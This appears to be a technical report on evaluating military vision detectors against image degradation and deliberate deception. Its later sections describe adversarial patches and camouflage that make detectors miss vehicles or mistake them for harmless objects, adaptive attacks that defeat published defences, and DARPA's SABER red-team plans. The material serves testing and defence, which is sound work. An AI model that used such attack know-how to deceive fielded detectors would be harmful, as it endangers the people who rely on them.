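Before they see the performance curve, officials should decide how large a drop they can accept. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* recommends this because the acceptable drop depends on the mission. A two-point drop might not matter for counting vehicles but might matter for identifying threats.

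Every step uses the same vehicles, so the differences between steps are not due to which images the tester happened to collect. But degrading 300 vehicles in six ways does not produce 1,800 independent vehicles, and the confidence interval at each step still depends on the original 300. The boxes also shrink with the image, so part of the drop may occur because the same error in a box's position lowers IoU more for small objects. Eventually a truck becomes too small for any analyst to recognise, and the tester has to decide in advance whether missing it counts as an error.

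### Simulating a different camera

Shrinking an image only roughly imitates a change of height or lens, because a real change also alters the blur and noise. Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019), in *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a program that turns satellite photographs into those a different camera would have taken. It blurs the image, resamples it, converts brightness into a count of electrons on the sensor, adds noise and rounds the result to the brightness levels the camera can store.

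The ground sampling distance (GSD) is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down:

GSD = pixel spacing × height ÷ focal length

The modulation transfer function (MTF) describes blur. If a camera photographs black and white stripes, the MTF is the share of their contrast that survives. It falls as the stripes get finer. For a perfect lens with a round opening, it is:

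MTF = (2 ÷ π) × [arccos x − x√(1 − x²)]

x = stripe frequency × wavelength of light × f-number

f-number = focal length ÷ aperture diameter

The pixels set a limit of their own, called the Nyquist frequency. At this frequency each stripe is one pixel wide, and the pixels cannot record finer stripes correctly:

Nyquist frequency = 1 ÷ (2 × pixel spacing)

Noise has two main sources. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects n electrons on average varies by about √n from one exposure to the next. The electronics add read noise when they measure each pixel's charge. Together:

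Noise = √(n + read noise²)

n is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 × f-number²)

Suppose a drone flies at 2,000 metres with pixels 5 micrometres apart, an aperture of 12.5 millimetres and read noise of 10 electrons. With a 50-millimetre lens, each pixel collects 400 electrons. The army wants to know what happens if it fits a 25-millimetre lens with the same aperture, which would let the drone watch a wider area. For green light with a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres, the equations give:

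| | 50 mm lens | 25 mm lens |
|---|---|---|
| GSD | 20 cm | 40 cm |
| Length of an 8-metre truck | 40 pixels | 20 pixels |
| f-number | 4 | 2 |
| Contrast the lens preserves at the Nyquist frequency | 75% | 87% |
| Electrons per pixel | 400 | 1,529 |
| Noise, in electrons | 22 | 40 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 18 | 38 |

The shorter lens gives a coarser but less noisy picture. If the tester had instead kept every second pixel of the original image, the truck would have had the right length, but the signal-to-noise ratio would have been about half the correct value. Widening the aperture also reduces noise. In the example images from Jaffe and colleagues, widening it from 0.50 to 0.75 metres made a satellite picture visibly cleaner at a focal length of 1 metre but made little difference at 0.2 metres.

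A tester can use these equations to convert a curve into an operating limit. With the 50-millimetre lens, a GSD of 25 centimetres corresponds to a height of 2,500 metres, so the detector in the first example should operate below that height.

A simulator can only remove detail. Images from the 50-millimetre lens can't show what a 100-millimetre lens would have captured, and any blur or noise in the originals stays in every simulated version. The simulator also needs the right settings. NRTK relies on pyBSM, an open-source sensor simulator that adds the effects of haze, air turbulence, vibration and poor focus. pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* has a worked example for a 200-millimetre lens that enters the focal length as 35 millimetres. A tester who copied that figure would simulate pixels that each span 5.7 times as much ground as they should.

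### Generic image filters

Many researchers use a simpler method that needs no information about the camera. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 filters to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The filters imitate noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as compression. They take little effort to apply, and researchers can easily compare models because everyone uses the same filters.

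The severity levels have no physical units, however. "Fog, level 3" does not correspond to a specific visibility in metres, so a tester cannot turn a failure at that level into a rule for crews. A higher level also does not always change the image more. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured how much various filters change an image, using peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the difference from the original grows. For a filter that imitates a damaged sensor, the ratio fell steadily from 24.9 decibels at level 1 to 16.0 at level 5. For another filter, called "Sensor Broken", it stayed between 19.05 and 19.12 decibels at all five levels.

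Generic filters may also add noise at the wrong stage. Cameras usually brighten dark areas when they convert sensor readings into an ordinary image file, which amplifies the noise there. *SpaceDG* (2026) therefore undoes the conversion, adds photon and read noise, and converts the image back. A filter that adds the same noise everywhere in the finished file will make shadows look cleaner than they would at night.

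According to *v1.0.0*, the notes for NRTK's first stable release, 12 of the toolkit's 27 ways of altering an image are ordinary adjustments to blur, brightness, colour, contrast, sharpness and noise. A tester who used NRTK may therefore not have simulated a sensor, so a test report should name the method and its settings.

### Ships in degraded satellite images

*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (September 2026) examines how good a satellite's images must be for onboard software to detect ships. The researchers began with 47 scenes at a GSD of 50 centimetres, containing more than 24,000 labelled ships in 53 classes. They made coarser versions at 100 and 200 centimetres, then varied blur and noise separately and together. Blur ranged from an MTF of 0.25 at the Nyquist frequency down to 0.005, which leaves almost no contrast in the finest detail. They tested three small detectors: NanoDet, YOLOv5s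 and YOLOX-S.

The table gives mAP@50 for the standard settings and the most severe ones. The standard MTF is 0.10, and the standard signal-to-noise ratio is 100 for dark areas and 250 for bright ones. Severe noise lowers the ratios to 5 and 10.

| Detector and GSD | Standard | Severe blur | Severe noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoDet, 100 cm | 0.271 | 0.246 | 0.239 | 0.201 |
| YOLOv5s, 100 cm | 0.383 | 0.327 | 0.331 | 0.230 |
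| YOLOX-S, 100 cm | 0.336 | 0.296 | 0.315 | 0.251 |
| NanoDet, 200 cm | 0.246 | 0.229 | 0.193 | 0.131 |
| YOLOv5s, 200 cm | 0.320 | 0.256 | 0.227 | 0.166 |
| YOLOX-S, 200 cm | 0.301 | 0.286 | 0.241 | 0.168 |

Resolution had the most consistent effect. When the GSD doubled, YOLOv5s lost an average of 6.7 points and YOLOX-S lost 5.0. Moderate blur and noise often had little effect, but severe blur and noise together had a larger one. In five of the six rows, the combined loss was greater than the sum of the two separate losses. At 100 centimetres, YOLOv5s lost 5.6 points with blur alone, 5.2 with noise alone, and 15.3 with both. A tester who varied only one factor at a time would have badly underestimated that loss.

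The researchers trained each detector from scratch at each setting, so the results help with choosing a camera for a model not yet built. They do not show how a finished model performs when its images get worse. The score of a vendor's fixed model would probably fall further, because the model was not trained on the degraded images. Each result also comes from a single training run, and some scores rose when the images got worse. NanoDet at 100 centimetres scored 0.271 at the standard noise level and 0.296 at a noisier one. Differences of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

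### Partly hidden military vehicles

In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO tested nine fixed versions of CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. They collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 classes, including T-72 and Leopard 2 tanks, and kept about 30 per class for testing. They hid parts of each photograph behind grey pixels, in steps of 5 per cent from nothing to the whole image. The grey areas took five forms: a screen sliding across from the left, six vertical bars, random squares of a grid, rain-like streaks and snow-like dots.

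Scattered dots and streaks reduced accuracy much more than large solid areas did. One model classified 81.0 per cent of the clear photographs correctly. With 80 per cent of the image hidden, its accuracy fell to 59.4 per cent with bars and 20.8 per cent with streaks. A test of one kind of obstruction can therefore be a poor guide to performance under another.

Scores on clear images did not predict robustness either. Two of the models had the same accuracy on clear photographs, 34.8 per cent. To compare how quickly accuracy fell, the researchers used the normalised area under the curve (NAUC):

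NAUC = average accuracy over all levels of hiding ÷ accuracy on clear images

On images with snow-like dots, the transformer had an NAUC of 60.0 per cent and the convolutional network 38.2 per cent. A transformer compares distant parts of an image from the start, whereas a convolutional network begins by combining neighbouring pixels, so small dots can corrupt nearly everything it computes.

NAUC can mislead a buyer, because dividing by the clear-image accuracy penalises models that start high. The researchers compared three versions of one model on the snow-like dots. Multiplying NAUC by the accuracy on clear images gives back the average accuracy, in the last column:

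| Version | Accuracy on clear images | NAUC | Average accuracy over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No military training | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Only the final layer trained on military vehicles | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole model trained on military vehicles | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

An army should prefer the fully trained version, which was at least as accurate as the untrained one at every level of hiding, even though the untrained version is the most robust by NAUC. Training only the final layer is more worrying, because it raised accuracy by 28 points on clear images but lowered it from 49.1 to 43.1 per cent when 30 per cent of the image was hidden.

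The levels refer to how much of the image is hidden, which may differ from how much of the vehicle is hidden. If the vehicle is in the right half of the photograph, a screen covering the left half hides none of it. Grey dots one to three pixels wide are also a crude substitute for snow, which blurs, reflects light and settles on the vehicle.

### Choosing combinations of faults

Faults can interact, so testers need to try them together, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 things that can degrade a car's camera and sorts them into five groups. In the group for faults that arise in use, a misplaced sensor, a vehicle impact, contaminants and unusual vehicle dynamics are each present or absent, while obstructions and lens scratches are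 each absent, low or high.

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. An impact also knocks the camera out of place, so removing the 36 combinations with an impact but no misplacement leaves 108, the number of rows in their grid. At 100 images a second, a computer could run a model on 1,000 images per row and finish all 108 rows in 18 minutes. But the other four groups have grids of 72, 36, 12 and 24 rows, and crossing all five grids gives about 80.6 million combinations. At the same speed and with 1,000 images each, those would take more than 25 years.

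Pairwise testing reduces the number by requiring only that every possible pair of states appear together in at least one row. For the 108-row grid, nine rows are enough:

| Obstructions | Scratches | Misplaced | Impact | Contaminants | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| None | Low | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| None | High | No | No | No | No |
| Low | None | No | No | No | No |
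| Low | Low | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Low | High | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| High | None | No | No | No | Yes |
| High | Low | No | No | Yes | No |
| High | High | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The set needs at least nine rows because obstructions and scratches alone have nine pairs of values. The tester would add a tenth row with no faults as a baseline. For all 22 factors, pairwise testing would probably need fewer than 30 rows, instead of the 80.6 million needed to test every combination.

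Pairwise testing relies on the assumption that one or two factors cause most failures. Suppose the detector fails only when the lens is heavily obstructed, heavily scratched and contaminated. The only row above with both heavy obstruction and heavy scratches has no contaminants, so the test would miss the failure. When a row fails, the tester also has to remove its faults one at a time to find out which was responsible. When the tests need little computing, as they do for a single group, running all 108 rows is better. Pairwise testing makes more sense for the full list, or for physical trials in which someone has to scratch a real lens.

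Shahbeigi and colleagues did not test a model with their grid, and some of its states would need new definitions first. They suggest calling a scratch "low" if the AI can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection, but the test is meant to measure whether a scratch impairs detection. A tester should define the levels by the scratch's width or the share of the lens it covers.

### Saliency maps

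A curve shows when a model fails, and a saliency map can help show which part of the image caused the failure. To make one by masking, the tester covers a small patch of the image with grey, runs the model again and records how far its confidence falls. After doing this for every patch, the tester colours each patch by the size of the fall. An image 224 pixels square has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map takes 196 runs. The method works even if the vendor keeps the model's inner workings secret, as long as the tester can submit images and receive scores.

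Suppose a detector labels a vehicle "military truck" with 0.90 confidence. Covering the truck's body lowers the confidence to 0.80, while covering the aiming marks in the corner of the picture lowers it to 0.25. The detector is probably relying on the marks, and the tester now knows to collect footage without them.

The map is weak evidence of how the model reaches its decisions. Grey patches make an image unlike anything in the training data, so the patch itself may cause errors. The TNO results show how much a few scattered grey pixels can affect a model's output. The map can also miss important features. If the model can recognise a tank from either its turret or its tracks, covering one leaves the other, so neither appears important. A bright area over the turret also does not show whether the model uses the turret's shape, its colour or the shadow beneath it.

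Other maps use a model's internal values instead of masking. Van Woerden and colleagues made some for one of their models. When rain-like streaks covered 20 per cent of the image, the highlighted area began to spread from the vehicle to the background, and at 70 per cent most of it had left the vehicle. This fits the fall in accuracy, but it comes from a few example pictures. A map is best used to raise suspicions, which the tester then checks by changing the suspected feature in many images and measuring the effect on the score.

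### New views from real photographs

A neural radiance field can show a vehicle from a new angle, which blur, noise and grey patches cannot do. It is a small neural network that learns the colour and density of every point in a scene from photographs taken from many positions. To draw a new view, a program traces a line from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to dense points that are not hidden behind others.

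Weihl, Wehbe and Wąsowski (2024), in *NeRF-To-Real Tester*, used this method to test four image classifiers and four programs that pick out landmarks for underwater navigation. They built ten scenes, each from at least 300 images and with about an hour and a half of training. They moved the virtual camera but kept the main object in view, so a classifier should have given the same answer as before, and the test needed no labels. In one case, a classifier called the object a "trash can" after the camera moved. The test measures only consistency, so a classifier that calls a tank a lorry from every angle would pass.

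They also rendered views from the same positions as the real photographs and compared the models' outputs on each pair. The outputs differed, and in 38 of 48 comparisons, a measure of the models' agreement was significantly related to a measure of image quality. The renderer may therefore have caused some apparent failures. Where the photographs covered part of the scene poorly, the program produced blurred patches and "ghost walls" that did not exist. Each scene also contains one particular object, so a hundred views of one truck provide little evidence about other trucks.

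### Whether simulated failures predict real ones

The most direct evidence comes from research on driving. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. It compared each model's score on filtered images with its score on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night.

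| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The filters are reasonably good at showing which models are more robust overall. They are much less reliable for particular conditions. For example, a frost filter predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did. The standard brightness filter makes images lighter, which helps explain the poor result for night. Even a high correlation only means that models which do well on simulated images tend to do well on real ones. An official with a pass mark needs to know a model's recall in real snow, and a model with recall of 87 per cent in simulated snow will not necessarily have the same recall in real snow.

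Similarly, the earlier *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every training method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs. Other researchers had argued that filters like ImageNet-C's have little to do with real conditions. Because of this doubt, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) varies the exposure, aperture and sensitivity of a real camera instead of using filters.

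A physics-based simulator should do better than a filter, but someone has to check it against a real sensor. For *Validation of infrared sensor model with field-collected imagery*, researchers flew small drones to seven measured distances and compared the signal-to-noise ratio in the real images with the model's estimates. A tester would still have to check that a detector makes the same mistakes on real and simulated images. Many simulations have not even been compared with a real sensor. *Shifting Focus by Reliability* (October 2026), a study of detectors that combine colour and thermal cameras, describes its simulated faults as "not calibrated replicas of a specific sensor".

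A model's score can also be a poor guide to how the whole system will behave under the same degradation. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied artificial faults to recorded driving data and then to the live sensors of a real car travelling at 20 kilometres an hour. On the recordings, simulated raindrops changed the steering commands more than a glass-like blur did (average squared errors of 0.80 and 0.23). On the road, the car completed its route with the strongest raindrops, but oversteered and failed with the blur at the three highest of five levels. A steering error on the road moves the car and so changes the camera's later images, which cannot happen in a recording.

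Kitware, which develops NRTK, describes the toolkit's results as "indicative rather than authoritative" in *Validation and Trust* (2026). It recommends NRTK for early screening, comparing models and finding possible weaknesses, but advises against using it as the only validation of a model, for certification or to predict real performance precisely. The toolkit also has technical limits. For example, its default settings assume visible light, and applying blur and then noise may not reproduce what happens when both occur at once.

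As of February 2026, Kitware had verified that the software calculated correctly and gave repeatable results. It said that work on operational realism, comparison with real-world benchmarks and independent validation was still in progress. Kitware was due to present tests on operational data at a naval workshop in March, but its *NAML 2026* (2026) lists the talk in a restricted session, so outsiders cannot assess the results. In an April webinar, *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) still called field data the "gold standard" and presented NRTK as a complement to it.

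An army can do some of this validation itself. In the first example, simulation put the detector's limit at a height of about 2,500 metres. The army could fly the drone at 2,000 and 2,500 metres, film 200 independent vehicles at each height and compare the real recall with the simulated figures of 90 and 87 per cent. If the real and simulated figures agree, the simulated scores for the heights in between become much more believable. If real recall at 2,500 metres is 70 per cent, the simulator leaves something out, and the army should set the limit from the flights.

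## Testing against deliberate deception

Adversarial robustness is how well a detector's performance holds up against an opponent who has studied it and can change exactly the parts of an image that most affect its output. Weather degrades an image regardless of which parts those are, so a detector that performs well in fog and noise may have very little adversarial robustness.

Deliberate changes to an image can fool a classifier more easily than random noise of the same size, in large part because their effects add up instead of cancelling out. A very simple classifier for images of 10,000 pixels might multiply each pixel's brightness by a weight of +1 or −1, add up the results and label the image "military truck" if the total is above zero. For one photograph, the total is 2,000. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by one brightness level out of 256 mostly cancels out, and typically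 shifts the total by √10,000, or 100. An opponent who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a weight of +1 by one level and brighten every pixel with a weight of −1 by one level, which lowers the total by 10,000. The classifier no longer labels the image a truck, although a person would see no difference in the picture.

For very small changes to an image, real networks behave roughly like a sum. In an image of n pixels, changes chosen by an opponent are about √n times as effective as random ones, so the opponent's advantage grows with the size of the image.

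Random tests need a huge number of trials to expose a rare failure, as the rule of three shows, but an attacker searches for one directly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) therefore recommends testing models with deliberate attacks even if they will face no attackers in use, because if a determined attacker cannot make a model fail, chance probably won't either.

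### The threat model

Whether a model survives depends on the threat model, a statement of what the opponent wants, knows and may change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks along much the same lines. The simple classifier gets opposite results under different threat models:

| What the opponent knows | What the opponent may change | Shift in the total | Still "truck"? |
|---|---|---|---|
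| Nothing | Every pixel, by 1 level | About 100 either way | Yes |
| The weights | Every pixel, by 1 level | −10,000 | No |
| The weights | A patch of 20 × 20 pixels, by 1 level | −400 | Yes |
| The weights | A patch of 20 × 20 pixels, by 50 levels | −20,000 | No |

An opponent may want the army's vehicle detector to miss a truck, label it as something harmless, or report trucks on empty ground. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes stickers that could make a model overlook an object or mistake a tank for a school bus. A test that counts only missed vehicles would not measure how often decoys fool the detector.

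Researchers call an attack white-box if the opponent knows everything about the model, and black-box if the opponent can at most submit images and see the output. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume full knowledge, following a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A detector's parameters are hard to replace. If an enemy recovers the model file from a crashed drone, the army has to retrain and retest the detector.

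The permitted changes may be digital or physical. A digital attack alters the image after the camera has taken it, usually with a limit on how much any pixel may change. Such an attack represents an opponent who has broken into the drone's data link. Most enemies who want to hide a truck cannot edit the drone's video, but they can make a physical change, such as covering the truck with a printed pattern. The pattern can change a small area of the image by any amount. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but they defend the simpler test, arguing that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

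### Measuring resistance

Once the threat model is fixed, testers can define two scores:

Accuracy under attack = share of images on which the model stays right after every permitted change

Average smallest change = average, over all images, of the smallest change that makes the model wrong

Testers usually can't compute either score exactly, because there are too many possible changes to try. Instead, they use attack software to search for a harmful change. The search can miss one, so both measured scores are upper limits, and the model may be weaker than they indicate.

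*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and keeping the worst result for each image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 40. Accuracy is 60 per cent under either attack, but an opponent who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 20 per cent.

For detectors, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, use the attack success rate:

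Attack success rate = 1 − (score under attack ÷ score on clean images)

An attack that cuts recall from 90 to 45 per cent has a success rate of 50 per cent, and so does one that cuts it from 40 to 20 per cent. An official therefore needs both recall scores as well as the success rate.

### GARD and Armory

According to DARPA (2019), when it launched its programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), existing defences protected models only against specific attacks that the defences' designers had chosen in advance. GARD funded better defences and better ways to test them. The resulting tools, described in DARPA (2021), include Armory, a testbed that runs attacks on a model under repeatable conditions. Armory takes many of these attacks from a library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. GARD also released APRICOT, a set of images for studying physical patches, and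 a collection of defences that Google researchers knew to be broken, which testers could use to practise finding faults.

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives results for object detectors tested on overhead views of simulated streets. Two published attacks, Robust DPatch and Adversarial Patch, each altered a patch in the scene. Some detectors received depth measurements as well as colour.

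| Detector | Attack | mAP | Share of objects missed | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | None | 0.65 | 0.29 | 3.1 |
| Colour | Robust DPatch | 0.43 | 0.40 | 16.9 |
| Colour | Adversarial Patch | 0.05 | 0.80 | 56.1 |
| Colour, with a defence | None | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| Colour, with a defence | Robust DPatch | 0.40 | 0.52 | 9.0 |
| Colour and depth | None | 0.66 | 0.29 | 2.9 |
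| Colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.59 | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| Colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.14 | 0.56 | 29.5 |

A tester who ran only Robust DPatch would report that the colour detector keeps two-thirds of its score. An opponent would use the stronger attack, so 0.05 is the better estimate of the detector's robustness. The defence reduced false detections but made the detector miss more objects, and it lowered mAP with or without an attack. Depth measurements helped against both attacks, but not enough to make the detector usable under the stronger one. Each row covers only 20 images, so the small differences may be due to chance.

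Patch size also affects how much damage an attack does. In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* (2021), which uses 100 real overhead images, one attack cut mAP from 0.284 to 0.142 with a patch 50 pixels square and to 0.071 with a patch 75 pixels square. The same results show that the attack success rate can mislead. With the smaller patch, adding a defence left mAP under attack almost unchanged, at 0.139 compared with 0.142 without it. The attack success rate still fell from 50 to 40 per cent, but only because the defence had lowered mAP on clean images from 0.284 to 0.232.

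GARD wound down in fiscal 2024, when the Pentagon requested $10 million for it, and the agency passed some of its tools to CDAO. They now belong partly to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Pentagon programme that funds shared software for testing vision models. JATIC's version of Armory began in 2023 as a copy of GARD's, according to Two Six Technologies' *open source strategy*. Another JATIC tool, HEART, offers some of the attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

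### Printed patches and camouflage

Physical attacks are hard to compare outdoors because the light and camera angle change between trials. Lian and colleagues therefore applied 23 published attacks to vehicles, people and traffic signs in a driving simulator and showed the results to 48 detectors. For each attack in the main comparison, they made 7,200 images covering three objects, ten kinds of weather, three places, five distances, eight directions and two camera elevations. As controls, they used the same scenes with unaltered objects and with random noise on the objects. The noise control matters because any strange texture might confuse a detector, even if it wasn't designed to.

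Attacks on vehicles lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50 per cent, while attacks on people lowered it by less than 20 per cent. Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle patterns worked better because they were optimised for three-dimensional objects, whereas most patterns for people are flat patches that work from only some angles. Success rates against vehicles ranged from below 20 per cent to above 70 per cent. Most attacks failed against the newest detectors, and many did worse than their inventors had reported.

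The 7,200 images show only three objects in three places, so the sample is much smaller than it seems. The simulator also leaves out the printing, creasing and fading of a real pattern. For an army, the more important limitation is that the patterns were ready-made. Their designers had optimised many of them against older detectors, so the benchmark shows that the newest detectors resist old patterns, but not how well they would resist patterns optimised against them.

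A patch that fools one detector may be easy for another to find. For *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Adam Van Etten of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, pasted ten published patches onto 1,667 satellite image tiles at random sizes and positions, and trained a second detector to find them. He reports that this detector achieved an F1 score of 0.999 on 1,029 test images. An army could run such a model alongside its vehicle detector and have an analyst check wherever it finds a patch.

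That result applies only to the ten patches the second detector was trained on, in images where software had pasted them on. It does not show that the detector would recognise a new patch, and Van Etten left patches designed to be inconspicuous for later work. The British company Advai and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, have since worked on such patches, developing printable patterns that could make a drone's model read a van as a tree or miss a vehicle altogether. Advai's chief executive says that the patterns can resemble existing ones and that the company can make them without access to the model's inner workings, according to *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a 2025 case study by DASA, the government body that funded Advai's early work. The case study gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the patterns work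 or whether a model like Van Etten's would detect them.

Adding a second kind of camera does not fully protect a system against deception. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on driving systems, describes a physical patch that hid people from visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time.

### Known attacks and new ones

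A model's resistance to known attacks is weak evidence that it will resist the next one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works, while the opponent needs only one that does. Developers have tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so the attacks may fail against a new defence for reasons a patient opponent could get around. Many attacks, for example, improve a pattern step by step according to how the model's output responds. Some defences scramble that response without removing the weakness, so the standard attack fails but a different one succeeds.

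Testers therefore use adaptive attacks, which they design for a particular defence after its developers have finished it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on held-out images. If the developers then change the defence, the tester has to start again. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes adaptive attacks that got past thirteen published defences, which their designers had tested and reported as successful. In the Armory results above, the defended colour detector has no score for the stronger attack because the software could not run that attack through the defence. An official should treat a missing score like this as an untested weakness.

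Adaptive testing is useful even if every defence eventually falls. Although a failed attack proves little, a successful one proves that a fault exists, and developers can act on it before an enemy finds it. Skilled testing also separates strong systems from weak ones. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) examined nine defences that adjust a model or its input while the model is running. Adaptive attacks cut the apparent robustness of four of them by more than half. None of the five defences that used an already robust model improved on that model alone, which gives a buyer reason to pay for the robust model and not for the extra computation.

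Such rankings depend on the testers. The same study could not offer a standard procedure because each defence needed its own attack. A team that spends a month on one vendor's detector and a day on another's will probably rank them wrongly. A useful report states the threat model, the time spent and what access the team had. Only a mathematical proof can show that no change to the input within a stated limit will fool the model.

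### SABER

Most of these tests give the attacker more advantages than a real enemy would have. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals for GARD's successor, notes that researchers usually assume full access to the model and complete control of its input. A patch on a battlefield has to work despite glare, weather and a moving camera. DARPA regards the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve, and considers it an open question how close an enemy could come. This is consistent with the advice of Carlini and colleagues to assume a well-informed opponent when judging a defence, because SABER has a different purpose, which is to estimate the risk to a particular system in the field.

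The programme plans to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack complete systems in two exercises. In the first, the team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle as it drives to a destination. In the second, it tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments, the first using only existing techniques. The team gets no passwords or model parameters in advance, but it may attack the scene, the sensors, the data links or the training data. It must make the AI fail, so taking over the steering directly does not count. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that testers will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much access matters.

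Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme manager's presentation, defines a score for the red team:

R = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, expressed on a common scale. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. The goal is for R to be 40 per cent higher in the last experiment than in the first.

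The team could reach that goal without doing more damage. With equal weights, if P is 0.8, T is 0.7 and C is 0.6, R is 1.43. If the team then prepares the same attack faster and more cheaply, lowering T to 0.4 and C to 0.3, R rises by 40 per cent to 2.0, although the vehicle drives no slower than before. A cheaper attack is more dangerous because more enemies can afford it, but an official deciding whether to field the vehicle needs P on its own. For the drones, the slides inconsistently enter the mission failure rate as the performance under attack. This would make R fall as attacks did more damage, so Bastian presumably intended the success rate.

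Contractors joined in 2026. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). On 4 May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract under which it and its partner, Scientific Systems Company, would develop physical attacks and take part in field tests of ground and air systems.

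No SABER results appeared to be public by early December 2026. DARPA's programme web page, *SABER*, still describes the operational risks as largely unknown and says that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Kitware's contract runs until about May 2028, so the main findings may not appear for some time. Bastian's plan also calls for parts of the work to be classified. The most useful results would show which attacks stopped which vehicle, and the Pentagon has the most reason to keep those secret.

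## Mathematical proofs and statistical guarantees

A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out every attack within a stated limit, at least for some images. But people use "guarantee" for three very different claims, so an official has to find out which one a vendor is making.

| Method | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | No image in a stated set makes the model break a stated rule | Changing each pixel by up to one brightness level can never hide the truck in this photograph |
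| Randomized smoothing | With high probability, no change below a stated size alters the answer for one image | With 95 per cent confidence, no change smaller than this will turn "truck" into "bus" |
| Conformal prediction | On future images like those used for calibration, errors stay below a chosen average rate | At least 80 per cent of boxes will contain the whole truck |

Formal verification and randomized smoothing usually give guarantees for one test image at a time. Proofs for 1,000 photographs do not cover the next photograph a drone takes. The share of test images with a proof is therefore an estimate from a sample, like any other test score, and needs a confidence interval.

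### A proof by hand

Consider a network that receives two pixels, x and y, with brightness from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

A = max(0, x + y)

B = max(0, x − y)

Score = A − B − 0.3

The network outputs "truck" if the score is above zero. For an image with x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, A is 1.0, B is 0.2 and the score is 0.5, so the output is "truck".

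Suppose an opponent can change each pixel by up to 0.05. Then x lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and y between 0.35 and 0.45. That puts A between 0.90 and 1.10, and B between 0.10 and 0.30. The score is at least 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.3 = 0.30, so the answer is "truck" for every image in the range. This is a complete proof, and it doesn't require running the network on any of the altered images.

If the opponent can change each pixel by up to 0.2, the same method fails. A now lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and B between 0 and 0.6, so the lower bound on the score is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.3. No image in this range fools the network, but the bound is too loose to show this because it combines the lowest A, which requires x = 0.4, with the highest B, which requires x = 0.8. In a deep network, each layer starts with ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

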